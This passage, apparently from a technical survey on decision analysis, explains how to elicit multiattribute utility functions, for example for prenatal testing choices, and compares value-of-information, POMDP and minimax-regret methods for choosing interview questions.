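Suppose the woman gives a utility of 0.8 to having only the baby from this pregnancy and 0.7 to having only a later one. These scaling constants add up to 1.5. Having both must have utility 1, so 1.5 + K × 0.56 = 1 and K is about −0.89. The negative K means each child partly makes up for the absence of the other. Her two coin tosses are worth 0.5 and 0.75. When the scaling constants add up to less than 1, K is positive and the attributes are worth more together than the sum of their separate utilities. When they add up to exactly 1, the function is additive.

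The scaling constants determine K, so the interviewer doesn't have to ask about it. But the last constant can no longer be found by subtracting the others from 1, so a multiplicative function needs one more number than an additive one. The table gives the counts for five attributes with four levels each, or 1,024 outcomes.

| Utility function | Numbers to find | With m = 5 and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
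| No structure | k^m − 2 | 1,022 |
| Multiplicative | m(k − 1) | 15 |
| Additive | m(k − 1) − 1 | 14 |

The woman's example has only two yes/no attributes, which is too few for the multiplicative form to save any questions. They give four outcomes, two of which have unknown utilities whether or not the form is used.

### The two stages of the interview

The usual interview for these functions comes from Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. Chajewska and Koller describe it as a gold standard in many applications.

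The interviewer first asks about one attribute at a time. She finds out which level is best and which is worst, then asks an indifference question about each level in between. If red is the best colour and grey the worst, she might ask what chance of red, with grey otherwise, would be as good as blue for certain. Everything else about the car stays the same, so the person can ignore it. The probability the person gives is the local value of blue.

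The local values do not show how much colour matters compared with power. To find the scaling constants, the interviewer chooses a reference outcome, often the worst one, and sets one attribute to its best level. She then asks for the probability at which the standard lottery is as good as this full outcome. If the reference is the worst outcome, this indifference probability is the scaling constant. Otherwise, she also has to measure the utility of the outcome with that attribute at its worst level and subtract it from the first, which takes up to 2m questions instead of m.

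Boutilier's example has three colours, four body types and three levels of power, so there are 36 cars and 34 utilities between the anchors. An additive function needs four questions about single attributes and two about whole cars.

The questions about whole cars are harder because the person has to think about every attribute, and mistakes in answering them also cause larger errors in the utilities. If the local value of blue is wrong by 0.05, the utility of a blue car is wrong by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the scaling constant for colour is wrong by 0.05, the utility of every red car is wrong by 0.05, unless another error offsets it.

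Asking people directly how important an attribute is does not give its scaling constant, because the constant depends on the attribute's range of levels. For example, the constant for power would be smaller if every car had between 250 and 300 horsepower. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, found this mistake in the planning of Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering firms. In 1972 a committee there had assigned weights to twelve objectives without explicitly considering how far each could vary.

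### Generalized additive functions

Additive and multiplicative functions treat all the attributes alike. But a woman may see this pregnancy and a later one as partial substitutes without feeling the same about the choice of test. A *generalized additive* function allows for this by adding up contributions from groups of attributes, called *factors*, which may overlap. With three attributes, for example, it could be

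u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃)

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn described these functions in 1967. His condition, as stated in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005), is that the person is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each factor. If this pregnancy and a later one belong to the same factor, the two coin tosses no longer have to be equally good, because they give different chances of having both children. An additive function is the special case in which each factor has one attribute. At the other extreme, a single factor containing all the attributes imposes no structure.

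Chajewska and Koller count the parameters for four attributes, A, B, C and D, with three levels each. Without structure, each of the 81 outcomes needs its own utility. Suppose instead that the factors are A alone, B with C, and C with D. Their tables have 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 entries, but the factors overlap, and removing the duplicates leaves 17 parameters. These are one for the reference outcome, two for the other levels of each attribute (8 in total), and four for the interactions in each of the two linked pairs (8 in total). Fixing the anchors at 1 and 0 removes two more, so the interviewer needs 15 indifference questions instead of 79.

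The reduction from 108 numbers to 27 that Chajewska, Koller and Parr suggest for prenatal testing comes from this function:

u = u₁(test) + u₂(loss, future pregnancy) + u₃(knowledge, loss, fetus)

The tables have 3, 6 and 18 entries, for a total of 27. Loss of the pregnancy appears in two of the tables, so by Chajewska and Koller's method of counting, only 23 entries are independent, and fixing the anchors leaves 21. Eliciting those 21 at the pace of Kuppermann's interviews takes about two hours.

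But this function assumes that the type of test changes utility by the same amount whatever happens afterwards. That is false for a woman who would find a miscarriage worse if she had chosen the riskier test. Putting test and loss into one factor would allow for her feelings, but would add four parameters.

### Local questions for overlapping factors

Overlapping factors complicate the interview because their separate contributions have no fixed meaning. Suppose one factor combines colour with doors and another combines doors with power. In the colour–doors table, a red two-door car has 10 points and a red four-door car has 5. Subtracting 5 from every two-door entry in this table and adding 5 to every two-door entry in the doors–power table leaves every car's total unchanged, and so does the reverse for four-door cars. After both changes, the first table gives the red two-door car 5 points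 and the red four-door car 10. Neither version shows which car the person prefers, because that also depends on the power.

An interviewer can avoid the problem by asking only about full outcomes. Braziunas and Boutilier attribute one such procedure to Gonzales and Perny. It works for any set of factors, but every question describes every attribute. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, in most problems people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes.

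Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing only the attributes that share a factor with the ones in the question. They call these fixed attributes the *conditioning set*. In one of their examples, seven attributes form the factors {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 7}, {2, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}. To ask about attributes 4 and 5, the interviewer has to fix attribute 2, which shares a factor with 4, and attribute 6, which shares one with 5, but she can leave out 1, 3 and 7.

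The question then becomes: with attributes 2 and 6 at their reference levels, what probability p would make getting this combination of attributes 4 and 5 for certain as good as a gamble that gives their best combination with probability p and their worst otherwise? The answer cannot depend on attributes 1, 3 and 7, because they affect only factors that don't contain 4 or 5. Those factors add the same amount to the utility of the certain option and of each gamble outcome, so they cancel when the two sides are equated.

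These local questions measure each factor on its own scale from 0 to 1. To put the factors on a common scale, the interviewer also needs the utilities of two full outcomes per factor, one with the factor at its best and one with it at its worst, with everything else at the reference levels. With m factors, this takes 2m full-outcome questions, or m if the reference outcome is also the worst. An additive model needs the same number, since each attribute is its own factor.

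The analyst finally adds up the factors and subtracts what the overlaps have counted twice. With r for the reference levels, the three-attribute example gives

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, r₃) + u(r₁, x₂, x₃) − u(r₁, x₂, r₃)

Braziunas and Boutilier use a car-rental problem to show how many questions this can save. The problem has 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars, but their model has only 13 factors, none with more than five attributes, and 378 parameters. At most 26 questions have to describe a whole car. The remaining questions still number in the hundreds, which is more than anyone would answer, and the simulated interviews discussed later stop well before reaching that many.

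Structure saves far fewer questions when few of the possible combinations exist. *Minimax regret based elicitation* also models a database of 186 apartments with 156 parameters. Asking about the apartments directly would take 184 questions if the best and worst were known.

### Learning the structure from other people's answers

In *Minimax regret based elicitation*, Braziunas and Boutilier assume that the interviewer already knows the factors and leave open how to find them. Asking the person is difficult because the utility of one attribute's level means little until she knows the levels of the others. Some structures are also hard to put into words. Chajewska and Koller give the example of three factors that pair attributes A with B, B with C, and C with A. No two of these attributes are independent in any of the usual senses, yet the function is simpler than one without structure.

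Chajewska and Koller therefore look for the structure in a database of earlier interviews. They assume the population consists of several groups, each with its own factors. Within a group, people's parameters follow a normal distribution, and each answer equals the utility calculated from that person's parameters, plus random error. The researchers don't know in advance who belongs to which group or what the factors are.

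Their program starts with a guess at the factors, estimates the groups and parameters that fit it, and scores the result by how probable it makes the data. It then tries small changes, such as adding an attribute to a factor, removing one or starting a new factor, and keeps those that raise the score. It repeats the search from several random starting points. The program can use incomplete interviews, including those of women who valued only 22 of the 108 outcomes.

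Chajewska and Koller applied this method to the answers of the 51 women who had completed Kuppermann's interview, treating their standard-gamble and rating-scale answers as two separate databases. They tried models with one, two and three groups. In both databases, the best model had three groups, and models scored higher when the groups had different factors than when they shared the same ones. The utilities for losing the pregnancy depended on whether the fetus had Down's syndrome and whether the woman could have a later pregnancy.

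The researchers warn that 51 women are too few to establish the true structure, and their simulations support this. They created artificial populations with three attributes and 12 outcomes. With one group and two overlapping factors, the program needed 100 to 750 people to find the factors. With two groups, it needed 1,000 to 5,000 to get the structure right or nearly right. With only 10 to 100 people, it always reported one additive group and one group without any structure, even when both groups had the same factors. The apparent differences between groups of pregnant women could therefore come from the small sample. The link between losing a pregnancy and having a later one is more believable, mainly because there is an obvious reason for it.

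Once a program has learned the factors, a new patient has to answer only as many questions as there are parameters. The program chooses a set of outcomes whose utilities determine all the parameters, then calculates the utilities of the other outcomes. This assumes the new patient's preferences have the same structure as those of earlier patients.

### What happens when independence fails

Suppose an interviewer wrongly assumes that the woman who most fears having no child has an additive utility function. With two yes/no attributes, the interviewer then needs only one question. The woman gives 0.8 to having only the baby from this pregnancy, so the interviewer subtracts 0.8 from 1 and assigns 0.2 to having only a later one, although her true utility for that outcome is 0.7.

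An error of this size can easily change the recommendation. If she had to choose between having only a later child for certain and a gamble with an even chance of both children or neither, the interviewer would recommend the gamble, because its expected utility would be calculated as 0.5, against 0.2 for the certain option. By her own preferences she should decline the gamble, and taking it would lower her expected utility by 0.2.

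The interviewer would discover the mistake by asking one more question. Chajewska and Koller recommend asking a few "redundant" questions about outcomes whose utilities the interviewer has already calculated, then comparing the answers with the predictions. Here the prediction is 0.2, but the woman would say 0.7.

The simplest way to check an additive function is to measure the last scaling constant instead of calculating it, and see whether the constants add up to 1. The woman's add up to 1.5. But with three or more attributes, interactions of opposite kinds can cancel out in this sum, so the interviewer should also ask about outcomes that differ from the worst in two or more attributes. Five attributes form ten pairs, so also testing one combination from each pair would bring the 14 questions to 25. That is still far below 1,022, but would leave most combinations untested. It would also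 miss interactions smaller than the usual error in the answers, though these are less likely to change a decision.

An interviewer can also test the assumptions before relying on them. To test utility independence, she repeats a gamble over one attribute with the others held at different levels and checks whether the indifference probability changes. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions for the multiplicative or additive form, with only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each assumption involves either trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one, so decision makers can reasonably be expected to judge whether it holds for them.

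At Woodward-Clyde, Keeney and a vice-president of one of the firms checked whether trade-offs between pairs of objectives depended on the other objectives. They judged that most did not, but found three exceptions. One involved the ability to attract investment from shareholders, which the planning committee dropped from the list after deciding that retained earnings and pay already covered it. Changing the attributes in this way can restore independence without a more complicated utility function.

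A third check compares the finished function with real choices. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem of twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe it was to land with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers used a more general function than the multiplicative one, with eight scaling constants for the three attributes. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his utility function implied, and considered the results satisfactory.

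The medical evidence is less favourable to simple additive functions. Chajewska and Koller report that researchers had used linear regression to look for additive structure in databases of utilities, including one from Kuppermann's interviews with pregnant women, and that it rarely seemed to exist. These results count against a single additive formula for all patients, but the regressions did not test for overlapping factors or for different structures in different groups.

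Keeney argues that additive and multiplicative functions can be good approximations even when their assumptions do not hold exactly. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* also discusses utility independence as a way to approximate preferences. Approximating is reasonable when the alternative is a ten-hour interview, since a tired patient's answers contain errors too. Health questionnaires that describe thousands of states also need such approximations in practice, and some use multiplicative functions. But the size of the error depends on which attributes interact. Ignoring a slight interaction between the test and the woman's knowledge of the result may do little harm, but treating a lost pregnancy and a later one as independent can lead to the wrong advice for her.

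## Why a good decision needs fewer answers than a full utility function

Suppose a patient must choose between option A, which gives her an outcome x for certain, and option B, which gives her the best outcome with probability 0.8 and the worst otherwise. B's expected utility is 0.8, but the interviewer doesn't know u, the utility of x. Finding u to within 0.01 means picking one of 100 intervals, which takes seven yes/no gamble questions by bisection. Choosing between A and B takes only one question, which is whether she prefers x or the standard lottery at p = 0.8. If she prefers x, u is above 0.8 and A is better, and if she prefers the lottery, B is better.

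In this example the question is the same as the decision, but usually the question is simpler. The woman choosing between surgery and the drug can also settle her choice by answering one standard-gamble question at 0.80, without having to weigh two treatments with different chances of cure, death and no change.

The utility functions for which an option is best form its *decision region*. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) describes a method that stops asking questions as soon as all the utility functions that fit the answers lie in one region, however many remain. The regions overlap if a small loss is acceptable. If the patient doesn't mind losing 0.05, A is good enough whenever u is at least 0.75 and B whenever u is at most 0.85, so one gamble with a probability anywhere between those two values is enough to choose an option.

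A counting argument like the one for full elicitation applies here. With q yes/no answers, an interviewer can reach at most 2^q different recommendations, so choosing among 81 options, each best for somebody, takes at least seven questions in the worst case. This minimum does not depend on the number of outcomes. An interviewer who asks only standard-gamble questions often needs more questions than this minimum, even with two options.

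### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* of a question is how much hearing the answer first is expected to improve the decision. Calculating it requires a *prior*, a probability distribution for the interviewer's beliefs about the utilities before asking. Suppose every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average is 0.5, so without asking anything the interviewer recommends B, worth 0.8.

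Suppose she first asks the question at 0.8. One patient in five prefers x, and for these patients u averages 0.9, so they get A. The rest get B. The average result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82, so the question is worth 0.02.

A question at 0.5 is worth nothing. Patients who prefer x to that gamble have an average utility of 0.75 for it, which is still below 0.8, so the interviewer recommends B whatever they answer. In general, a question at p has no value up to p = 0.6, and above that its value is

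(1 − p)·(p − 0.6)/2

This peaks at p = 0.8. Learning u exactly would also be worth 0.02, because it would lead to the same choices. The other six questions in the bisection add nothing to this decision.

These figures assume correct answers. Suppose instead that answers follow the error model from the discussion of wrong answers, with a patient making a mistake 10% of the time when the two sides differ by 0.2. Most mistakes then come from patients whose u is close to 0.8, who lose little from a wrong answer. Even so, the mistakes reduce the value of the question from 0.02 to about 0.009.

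### An interview that stops when the decision is good enough

Chajewska, Koller and Parr built an interview around this measure. Their program starts with a prior over all the patient's utilities, which it can estimate from the answers of earlier patients. It recommends a *strategy*, a complete plan that covers later choices as well. In prenatal testing, a strategy specifies which test to have and what to do after each possible result. The program repeats four steps:

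1. Find the best strategy given the current distribution over utilities.
2. Estimate the expected utility loss from recommending it, and stop if this is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise, ask the yes/no gamble question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

For the first step, the program can replace each unknown utility with its mean and solve an ordinary decision problem. This works because a strategy's expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities, so its average over all the utility functions the patient might have equals its value at the average utilities. In the example, the program compares 0.5 with 0.8.

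For the second step, the program draws many utility functions at random from the current distribution. It finds the best strategy for each, calculates how much a patient with those utilities would lose by following the recommendation, and averages the losses. In the example, the expected loss from B before any questions is 0.02, because one patient in five would do better with A, by 0.1 on average. The program would recommend B without asking anything if the threshold were 0.05, but would ask one question if it were 0.01.

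The last step treats answers as reliable. If the patient prefers an outcome to a gamble at p, the program rules out every utility function that gives the outcome a utility less than p. The next question can be about any outcome, whereas an ordinary standard gamble would continue with the same outcome until it found the indifference probability.

This also tends to make the questions easier. The program sets each gamble at the probability where the recommendation would change, which is usually some distance from the patient's own indifference probability. A patient with a utility of 0.3 for x will have little trouble with a gamble at 0.8.

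### Where to set the gamble

For each outcome, the program could set p to any value between 0 and 1. Chajewska, Koller and Parr prove two results that narrow the choice to a short list. They at first assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent in the prior.

The best value of p is always one at which two strategies tie. In the opening example, A and B tie at 0.8. Suppose the interviewer asks at 0.7 instead. Patients with utilities between 0.7 and 0.8 prefer x, so she recommends A, but they would be better off with B. Moving the question to 0.8 corrects the recommendation for these patients and changes it for nobody else.

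The same reasoning applies to every question whose two answers lead to different strategies. Each strategy's expected utility is a linear function of one outcome's utility, so two strategies tie at one point at most. If the gamble is set anywhere else, some patients get the worse strategy, and moving the gamble to the tie corrects this. The program may then find better strategies for the two new groups, which can only add to the value.

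With K strategies there could be K(K − 1)/2 ties between pairs, but at most 2K − 1 values of p need checking. As p rises, average utility rises both among patients whose utility is above p and among those below it. Once a strategy stops being the best for one of these groups, it never becomes the best for that group again, which limits how many times the best strategy can change.

K could still be very large. Suppose a test has ten possible readings and the doctor can choose between two treatments after each. A strategy assigns a treatment to every reading, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies. The second result is that the decision tree has at least as many nodes as there are *viable* strategies, those that are best for at least one value of the utility in question, with the other utilities at their means. If each treatment leads to a single outcome, this tree has one node for the test, ten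 for the choices and twenty for the outcomes, so at most 31 of the 1,024 strategies can be viable.

The proof works backwards from the ends of the tree. At each node, the program plots the best achievable expected utility against the unknown utility. At an endpoint, the graph is a single straight line. At a chance node, it is a weighted average of the branches' graphs, so it bends only where one of them bends. At a choice node, it is the upper edge of the branches' graphs, and each of their lines can appear in that edge only once. The graph at a chance or choice node therefore has no more straight pieces than its branches' graphs have in total.

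Independence is a poor assumption for prenatal decisions, where a woman's answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome gives information about her utilities for the others. The method still works if the prior is a joint normal distribution, because the expected value of every other utility is then a linear function of the one in the question. But the first answer cuts off part of the distribution, so it is no longer normal. The program therefore uses a normal approximation to choose questions but checks the stopping rule against the exact distribution. An approximation error can waste a question, but it doesn't make the program underestimate the remaining loss.

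### When no single question has any value

Chajewska, Koller and Parr value each question as if it were the last. Their rule is therefore *myopic*, and it fails when the example changes slightly. Suppose option A now gives an even chance of two outcomes, x and y, with unknown utilities u and v. The prior for each utility is uniform between 0 and 1, and B is still worth 0.8.

Whatever the patient answers about x, the expected utility of x cannot exceed 1, and that of y stays at 0.5. Option A is therefore worth at most (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and B remains the recommendation. The same holds for an answer about y. So no single question about x or y has any value, even an indifference question that would reveal u exactly.

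Yet A is better than B when u + v is above 1.6, which has a probability of 8%. Patients in that range would gain about 0.067 on average, so knowing both utilities is worth about 0.005.

An interviewer who uses the value of information to decide when to stop would ask nothing here. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) suggests it as a useful measure for ending an interview, and this example shows the risk. Chajewska, Koller and Parr's stopping rule is safer because it uses the expected loss, which is 0.005 here, so with a threshold of 0.001 their program would continue. But every question would have a value of zero, so the program would have no basis for choosing among them.

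*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with much higher stakes. There are seven outcomes, and the first six form a ring. A person is known to like two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, and all six possible pairs are equally likely. The two liked outcomes have utilities between 0.9 and 1, and the other four in the ring have utilities between 0 and 0.1. Six of the options, one for each neighbouring pair, give an even chance of either outcome in the pair. The seventh option gives the last outcome for certain, with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

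Without any questions, the safe option is best, with an expected utility of 0.75. Suppose the interviewer learns that the person likes the first outcome. Two pairs remain possible, and the better of the remaining gambles has an expected utility of only about 0.725, so the safe option is still best. The myopic rule therefore gives every question a value of zero. But two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95.

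Myopic questioning can do far worse still when the questions are arbitrary tests. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) constructs a problem that shows this. In a medical version, there are 1,024 equally likely diseases, numbered in binary, each with two variants. One test shows the variant. Ten others each show one binary digit of the disease's number, but all the digits are reversed in one of the variants. None of these eleven tests changes the probability of any disease by itself, so the myopic rule gives them no value. It instead tests for one disease at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average, while the eleven together always identify the disease.

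Standard gambles cannot form a code of this kind, because preferring x to a gamble means the same thing whatever the person's other utilities are. The result rules out a general guarantee for the myopic rule, without showing that the rule usually does this badly with utilities.

The same paper proposes a different one-step rule, which is to ask the question expected to separate the most pairs of possibilities that call for different decisions, weighted by their probabilities. In the two-outcome example, this rule would select a question about x. A question at 0.6 is useful because v is at most 1, so A cannot be better than B if u is below 0.6.

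The rule's average number of questions is at most 2·ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible average, where p_min is the probability of the least likely combination of utility values. If u and v can each take 20 equally likely values, there are 400 combinations and the factor is about 13. With 20 such utilities, the factor is about 121, which is too loose to be much practical use.

### Planning the whole interview

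Boutilier's remedy is to plan sequences of questions. He treats the interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of how to act over time when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the patient's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the program either asks a question or makes a recommendation. Each question carries a penalty for burdens such as the patient's time and effort, and the answer may be wrong with a known probability. A recommendation ends the interview, and its reward is its expected utility.

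Let P be the program's current distribution over utilities. The value of being in that position, V(P), is the larger of two quantities. One is the expected utility of the best recommendation now. The other is the best result from asking a question q and continuing optimally:

−c(q) + γ·[Pr(yes)·V(P after yes) + Pr(no)·V(P after no)]

Here c(q) is the cost of the question, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Unlike the myopic rule, this equation has V on both sides, so an answer can have value because it makes later questions useful, even if it doesn't change the recommendation. The program stops when no sequence of questions is worth its cost, so it needs no separate stopping threshold.

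In the two-outcome example without discounting, the best plan with at most two questions is to ask about x first, at p ≈ 0.73. If the patient prefers the gamble, the program recommends B. If she prefers x, it asks about y at the same p and recommends A only if she prefers y to the gamble too. About 7% of patients get A, and the plan gains 0.0047, almost 90% of the gain from knowing both utilities exactly. Most patients answer only the first question, so the average is 1.27 questions. The plan is worth following if each question subtracts 0.001 from the gain, but not if each subtracts 0.005.

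Finding such plans is hard in general because there are infinitely many possible distributions and infinitely many values of p. Boutilier represents the distribution as a mixture of simple ones, such as uniform distributions. Each answer can split every component in two, so one component can become 2^t after t questions unless the program discards or merges some. Before any interviews, the program estimates the values of questions by repeatedly applying the equation to randomly chosen distributions. For four outcomes and six options, this took a little over three hours on a computer of the time. Choosing a question during an interview then took a few hundredths of a second.

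The approximation was not very reliable. Boutilier reports that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. In the seven-outcome example, it sometimes kept asking about one outcome when it already had enough information to recommend the right option.

He blames errors in the approximate values, but one of his shortcuts probably contributes. It computes a question's value under a mixture as the weighted average of its values under each component. This is correct only if the same plan is best for every component, and otherwise it is too high. In the seven-outcome example, a program given the pair could achieve 0.95 whichever pair it was, so the average is also 0.95, but a program not given the pair can achieve only 0.75 without asking more questions.

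Researchers already knew about the weakness of myopic rules and used them anyway. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) explain that an exact calculation is intractable because it has to consider every possible sequence of observations. Their paper, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, proposes approximating the value of a long series of tests using the statistical properties of large samples. Three years after Boutilier's paper, Braziunas and Boutilier returned to the myopic rule for generalized additive utilities because the optimal plan was too hard to compute. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* also uses the myopic rule. A practical compromise would be to look two or three questions ahead when no single question has any value, since two questions are enough to make a difference in both examples above.

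### Recommending without a prior

All the methods so far use a prior to choose the recommendation. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, instead keep only a set of utility functions that fit the answers, without saying which are more likely. The *regret* of an option, for a given utility function, is the expected utility of the best option minus the expected utility of that option. An option's *maximum regret* is its largest regret over all the utility functions in the set. The *minimax regret* rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

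In the original example, with one unknown utility u between 0 and 1, the maximum regret is 0.2 for option B, when u is 1, and 0.8 for option A, when u is 0. The rule therefore selects B, and the patient cannot lose more than 0.2 by choosing it.

With many outcomes, the program compares the options two at a time. For options d and d′, it finds the utilities that make d′ better than d by the largest margin. This margin is a weighted sum of the unknown utilities, and the answers restrict those utilities through linear inequalities, so finding the maximum is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The maximum regret of d is the largest of these margins over all the other options. With 81 options, there are 6,480 ordered pairs, each requiring one linear program.

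With standard gambles, each answer sets an upper or lower bound on a single utility, so the program can find the worst case directly. It gives an outcome the highest utility its bounds allow if d′ makes that outcome more likely than d does, and the lowest if d′ makes it less likely. Answers that compare two outcomes with each other link their utilities, so the program then needs the full calculation.

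### Three ways to choose questions by regret

Wang and Boutilier compare three rules for choosing the next question. All three are myopic, and all use the minimax regret that would remain after each answer:

- *Maximin improvement* chooses the question that reduces regret most in the worse of the two cases.
- *Maximum average improvement* chooses the one with the highest simple average of the two reductions.
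- *Maximum expected improvement* weights the reductions by the probabilities of the answers.

The last rule needs a prior only to choose questions, and Wang and Boutilier use a uniform one. The table applies the three rules and the value of information to the example with one unknown utility, where the minimax regret starts at 0.2.

| Question at | Regret left if she prefers x | Regret left if she prefers the gamble | Worst-case reduction | Average reduction | Expected reduction | Value of information |
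|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.015 |

All four measures favour the question at 0.8, but they differ on whether the one at 0.5 is useful. If the patient prefers that gamble, u is below 0.5 and B is certainly the better option. This answer has no value of information, because B was already the recommendation, but it reduces regret by ruling out the possibility that B is wrong.

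The three regret rules behave differently in the two-outcome example. The minimax regret again starts at 0.2, which is B's regret if u and v are both 1. Whichever gamble a question offers, the patient may prefer x. Both utilities may then still be 1, so B's maximum regret stays at 0.2. Option A's maximum regret is still higher because v may be 0. Every question therefore has a worst-case reduction of zero, and under the maximin rule elicitation stops before the first question.

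The average rule does give questions a positive score here. If the patient prefers the gamble to x at a probability p of 0.6 or below, B is certainly best and the regret falls to zero, so every question in this range has an average reduction of 0.1. But the range includes p = 0, where the gamble offers only the worst outcome and nobody with a positive utility for x would choose it. An interviewer following the rule could therefore keep asking that question indefinitely and learn nothing.

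Weighting the reduction in regret from each answer by that answer's probability solves the problem. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the patient prefers the gamble is p, so the expected reduction is 0.2p for p up to 0.6, where it peaks at 0.12. Under this rule, the first question is about x at 0.6, and if the patient prefers x, the next is about y. Wang and Boutilier prove that the rule never gets stuck in either way. As long as any regret remains, some question has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the chosen question reduces the regret.

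They also show that the best question is quick to compute for all three rules. As p rises, the regret left after the patient prefers the outcome never rises, and the regret left after she prefers the gamble never falls. Both are made up of straight-line segments. The maximin question lies where the two cross, the best average lies at a bend in one of them, and the expected improvement between bends is a quadratic function of p with a simple solution. The computing time grows linearly with the number of outcomes and, at worst, with the square of the number of options.

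*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) extends the approach to products with too many possible configurations to list. One of its rules for choosing questions has the best theoretical guarantee and always halves the widest remaining interval, whether or not that interval affects the decision. Another rule concentrates on the utilities that matter to the current recommendation. It has weaker guarantees but needed fewer questions in simulations. The first rule is close to full elicitation, so this suggests that much of the saving comes from not measuring irrelevant utilities.

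No rule that uses only standard gambles about single outcomes can always finish quickly. In the two-outcome example, A is better when u + v is above 1.6, but the interviewer learns from each question only whether u or v is above or below some number. If a patient's utilities add up to very nearly 1.6, the interviewer may need many questions to prove which option is better, even though either would serve her almost equally well. The interviewer can avoid this by stopping at a small positive regret.

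### What each approach guarantees

A Bayesian method works from a prior and controls the average loss. In the first example, recommending B without asking any questions has an expected loss of 0.02, so a Bayesian program with a threshold of 0.03 would recommend B immediately. But one patient in five would have been better off with A, and some of them would lose almost 0.2. A regret-based program with the same threshold would have to ask a question first. Boutilier and colleagues argue that a good average is "of cold comfort" to someone whose own recommendation is far from the best. They report that this has led to disputes with companies that use such programs for purchasing and want a limit on how much money they could be missing out on.

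The maximum regret is also an upper limit on the expected loss for any prior within the same bounds. This protection requires extra questions to exclude utilities that almost nobody has. If a thousand earlier patients all gave x a utility below 0.5, a doctor could reasonably recommend B without asking, but the regret rule would not use that evidence.

Adding an option can also change which of the others minimax regret recommends. Let u again be anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose one option is worth 0.2 + 0.5u and another is worth 0.5. Their maximum regrets are 0.3 and 0.2, so the rule recommends the second. If a third option worth u is added, the maximum regrets become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rule recommends the first. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but regard worries about the rule's pessimism as largely unfounded when the rule guides an interview, because a few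 questions bring the regret down. Once the maximum regret reaches zero, the recommended option is the best one, so the anomaly disappears.

A wrong prior does more damage to a Bayesian method, because the prior determines the recommendation, the choice of questions and when to stop. Suppose the prior in the first example assigns zero probability to values of u above 0.8. The program calculates an expected loss of zero and recommends B at once. A patient whose utility is 0.95 loses 0.15, and nothing in the interview would reveal the mistake. Good priors are also hard to obtain. Chajewska, Koller and Parr note that many medical centres collect large databases of utilities, but their own database of 51 women was too small to estimate how the utilities of different outcomes vary together.

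With maximum expected improvement, the prior affects only how fast the regret falls. Wang and Boutilier tested this by drawing utilities from a sharply peaked distribution while the program used a uniform prior, and the regret still fell quickly. A confidently wrong prior would have been a harder test than a vague uniform one. With such a prior, the guarantee would still hold, but the interview could take much longer.

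The regret guarantee holds only if the answers are correct. If a patient with a utility of 0.7 mistakenly prefers x to the gamble at 0.8, the program recommends A with a stated regret of zero, and she loses 0.1. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) points out that two contradictory answers can leave no utility function that fits both. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* allows for mistakes by requiring only that the preferred result's utility be no more than a fixed margin below the other's. This keeps small errors from ruling out the true utilities, but it leaves a wider range of possible utilities after every answer. A Bayesian method can instead include an error rate, as Boutilier's does, so that a wrong answer makes the true utilities less probable without ruling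 them out.

The error rate can be wrong too. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) studied a related method in which people say how strongly they prefer one option to another. Their program stops once it calculates a probability of at most 10% that the recommended option is more than 5% worse than the best. This calculation remains valid when questions are chosen adaptively, because each choice depends on the person's preferences only through the earlier answers, but it is invalid if the program assumes too little error in those answers. In simulations with very inconsistent answers, the recommended option was more than 5% worse than the best in 17.1–17.7% of the interviews that ended under this rule. With a more cautious assumption about errors, the figure was at most 9.5%.

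Given these weaknesses, the reasonable choice depends on what the interviewer knows. A Bayesian method makes sense for a clinic with a large database of similar patients and a good estimate of how often those patients make mistakes. Minimax regret suits a new type of decision, or one in which a rare large loss is unacceptable, provided the interviewer checks the answers that matter most.

Both approaches save questions by learning only what one decision requires, so the questioning may have to start again when the options change. A patient who has said that u is below 0.8 has settled the choice between A and B. If a new option C, worth 0.4, replaces B, the interviewer has to ask another question. The heart-transplant project elicits each person's whole utility function because the possible allocation policies change with the supply of donors and with medical practice. This is practical because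 the project assumes that utility is a weighted sum of a few objectives.

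## Simulated interviews and the question counts they report

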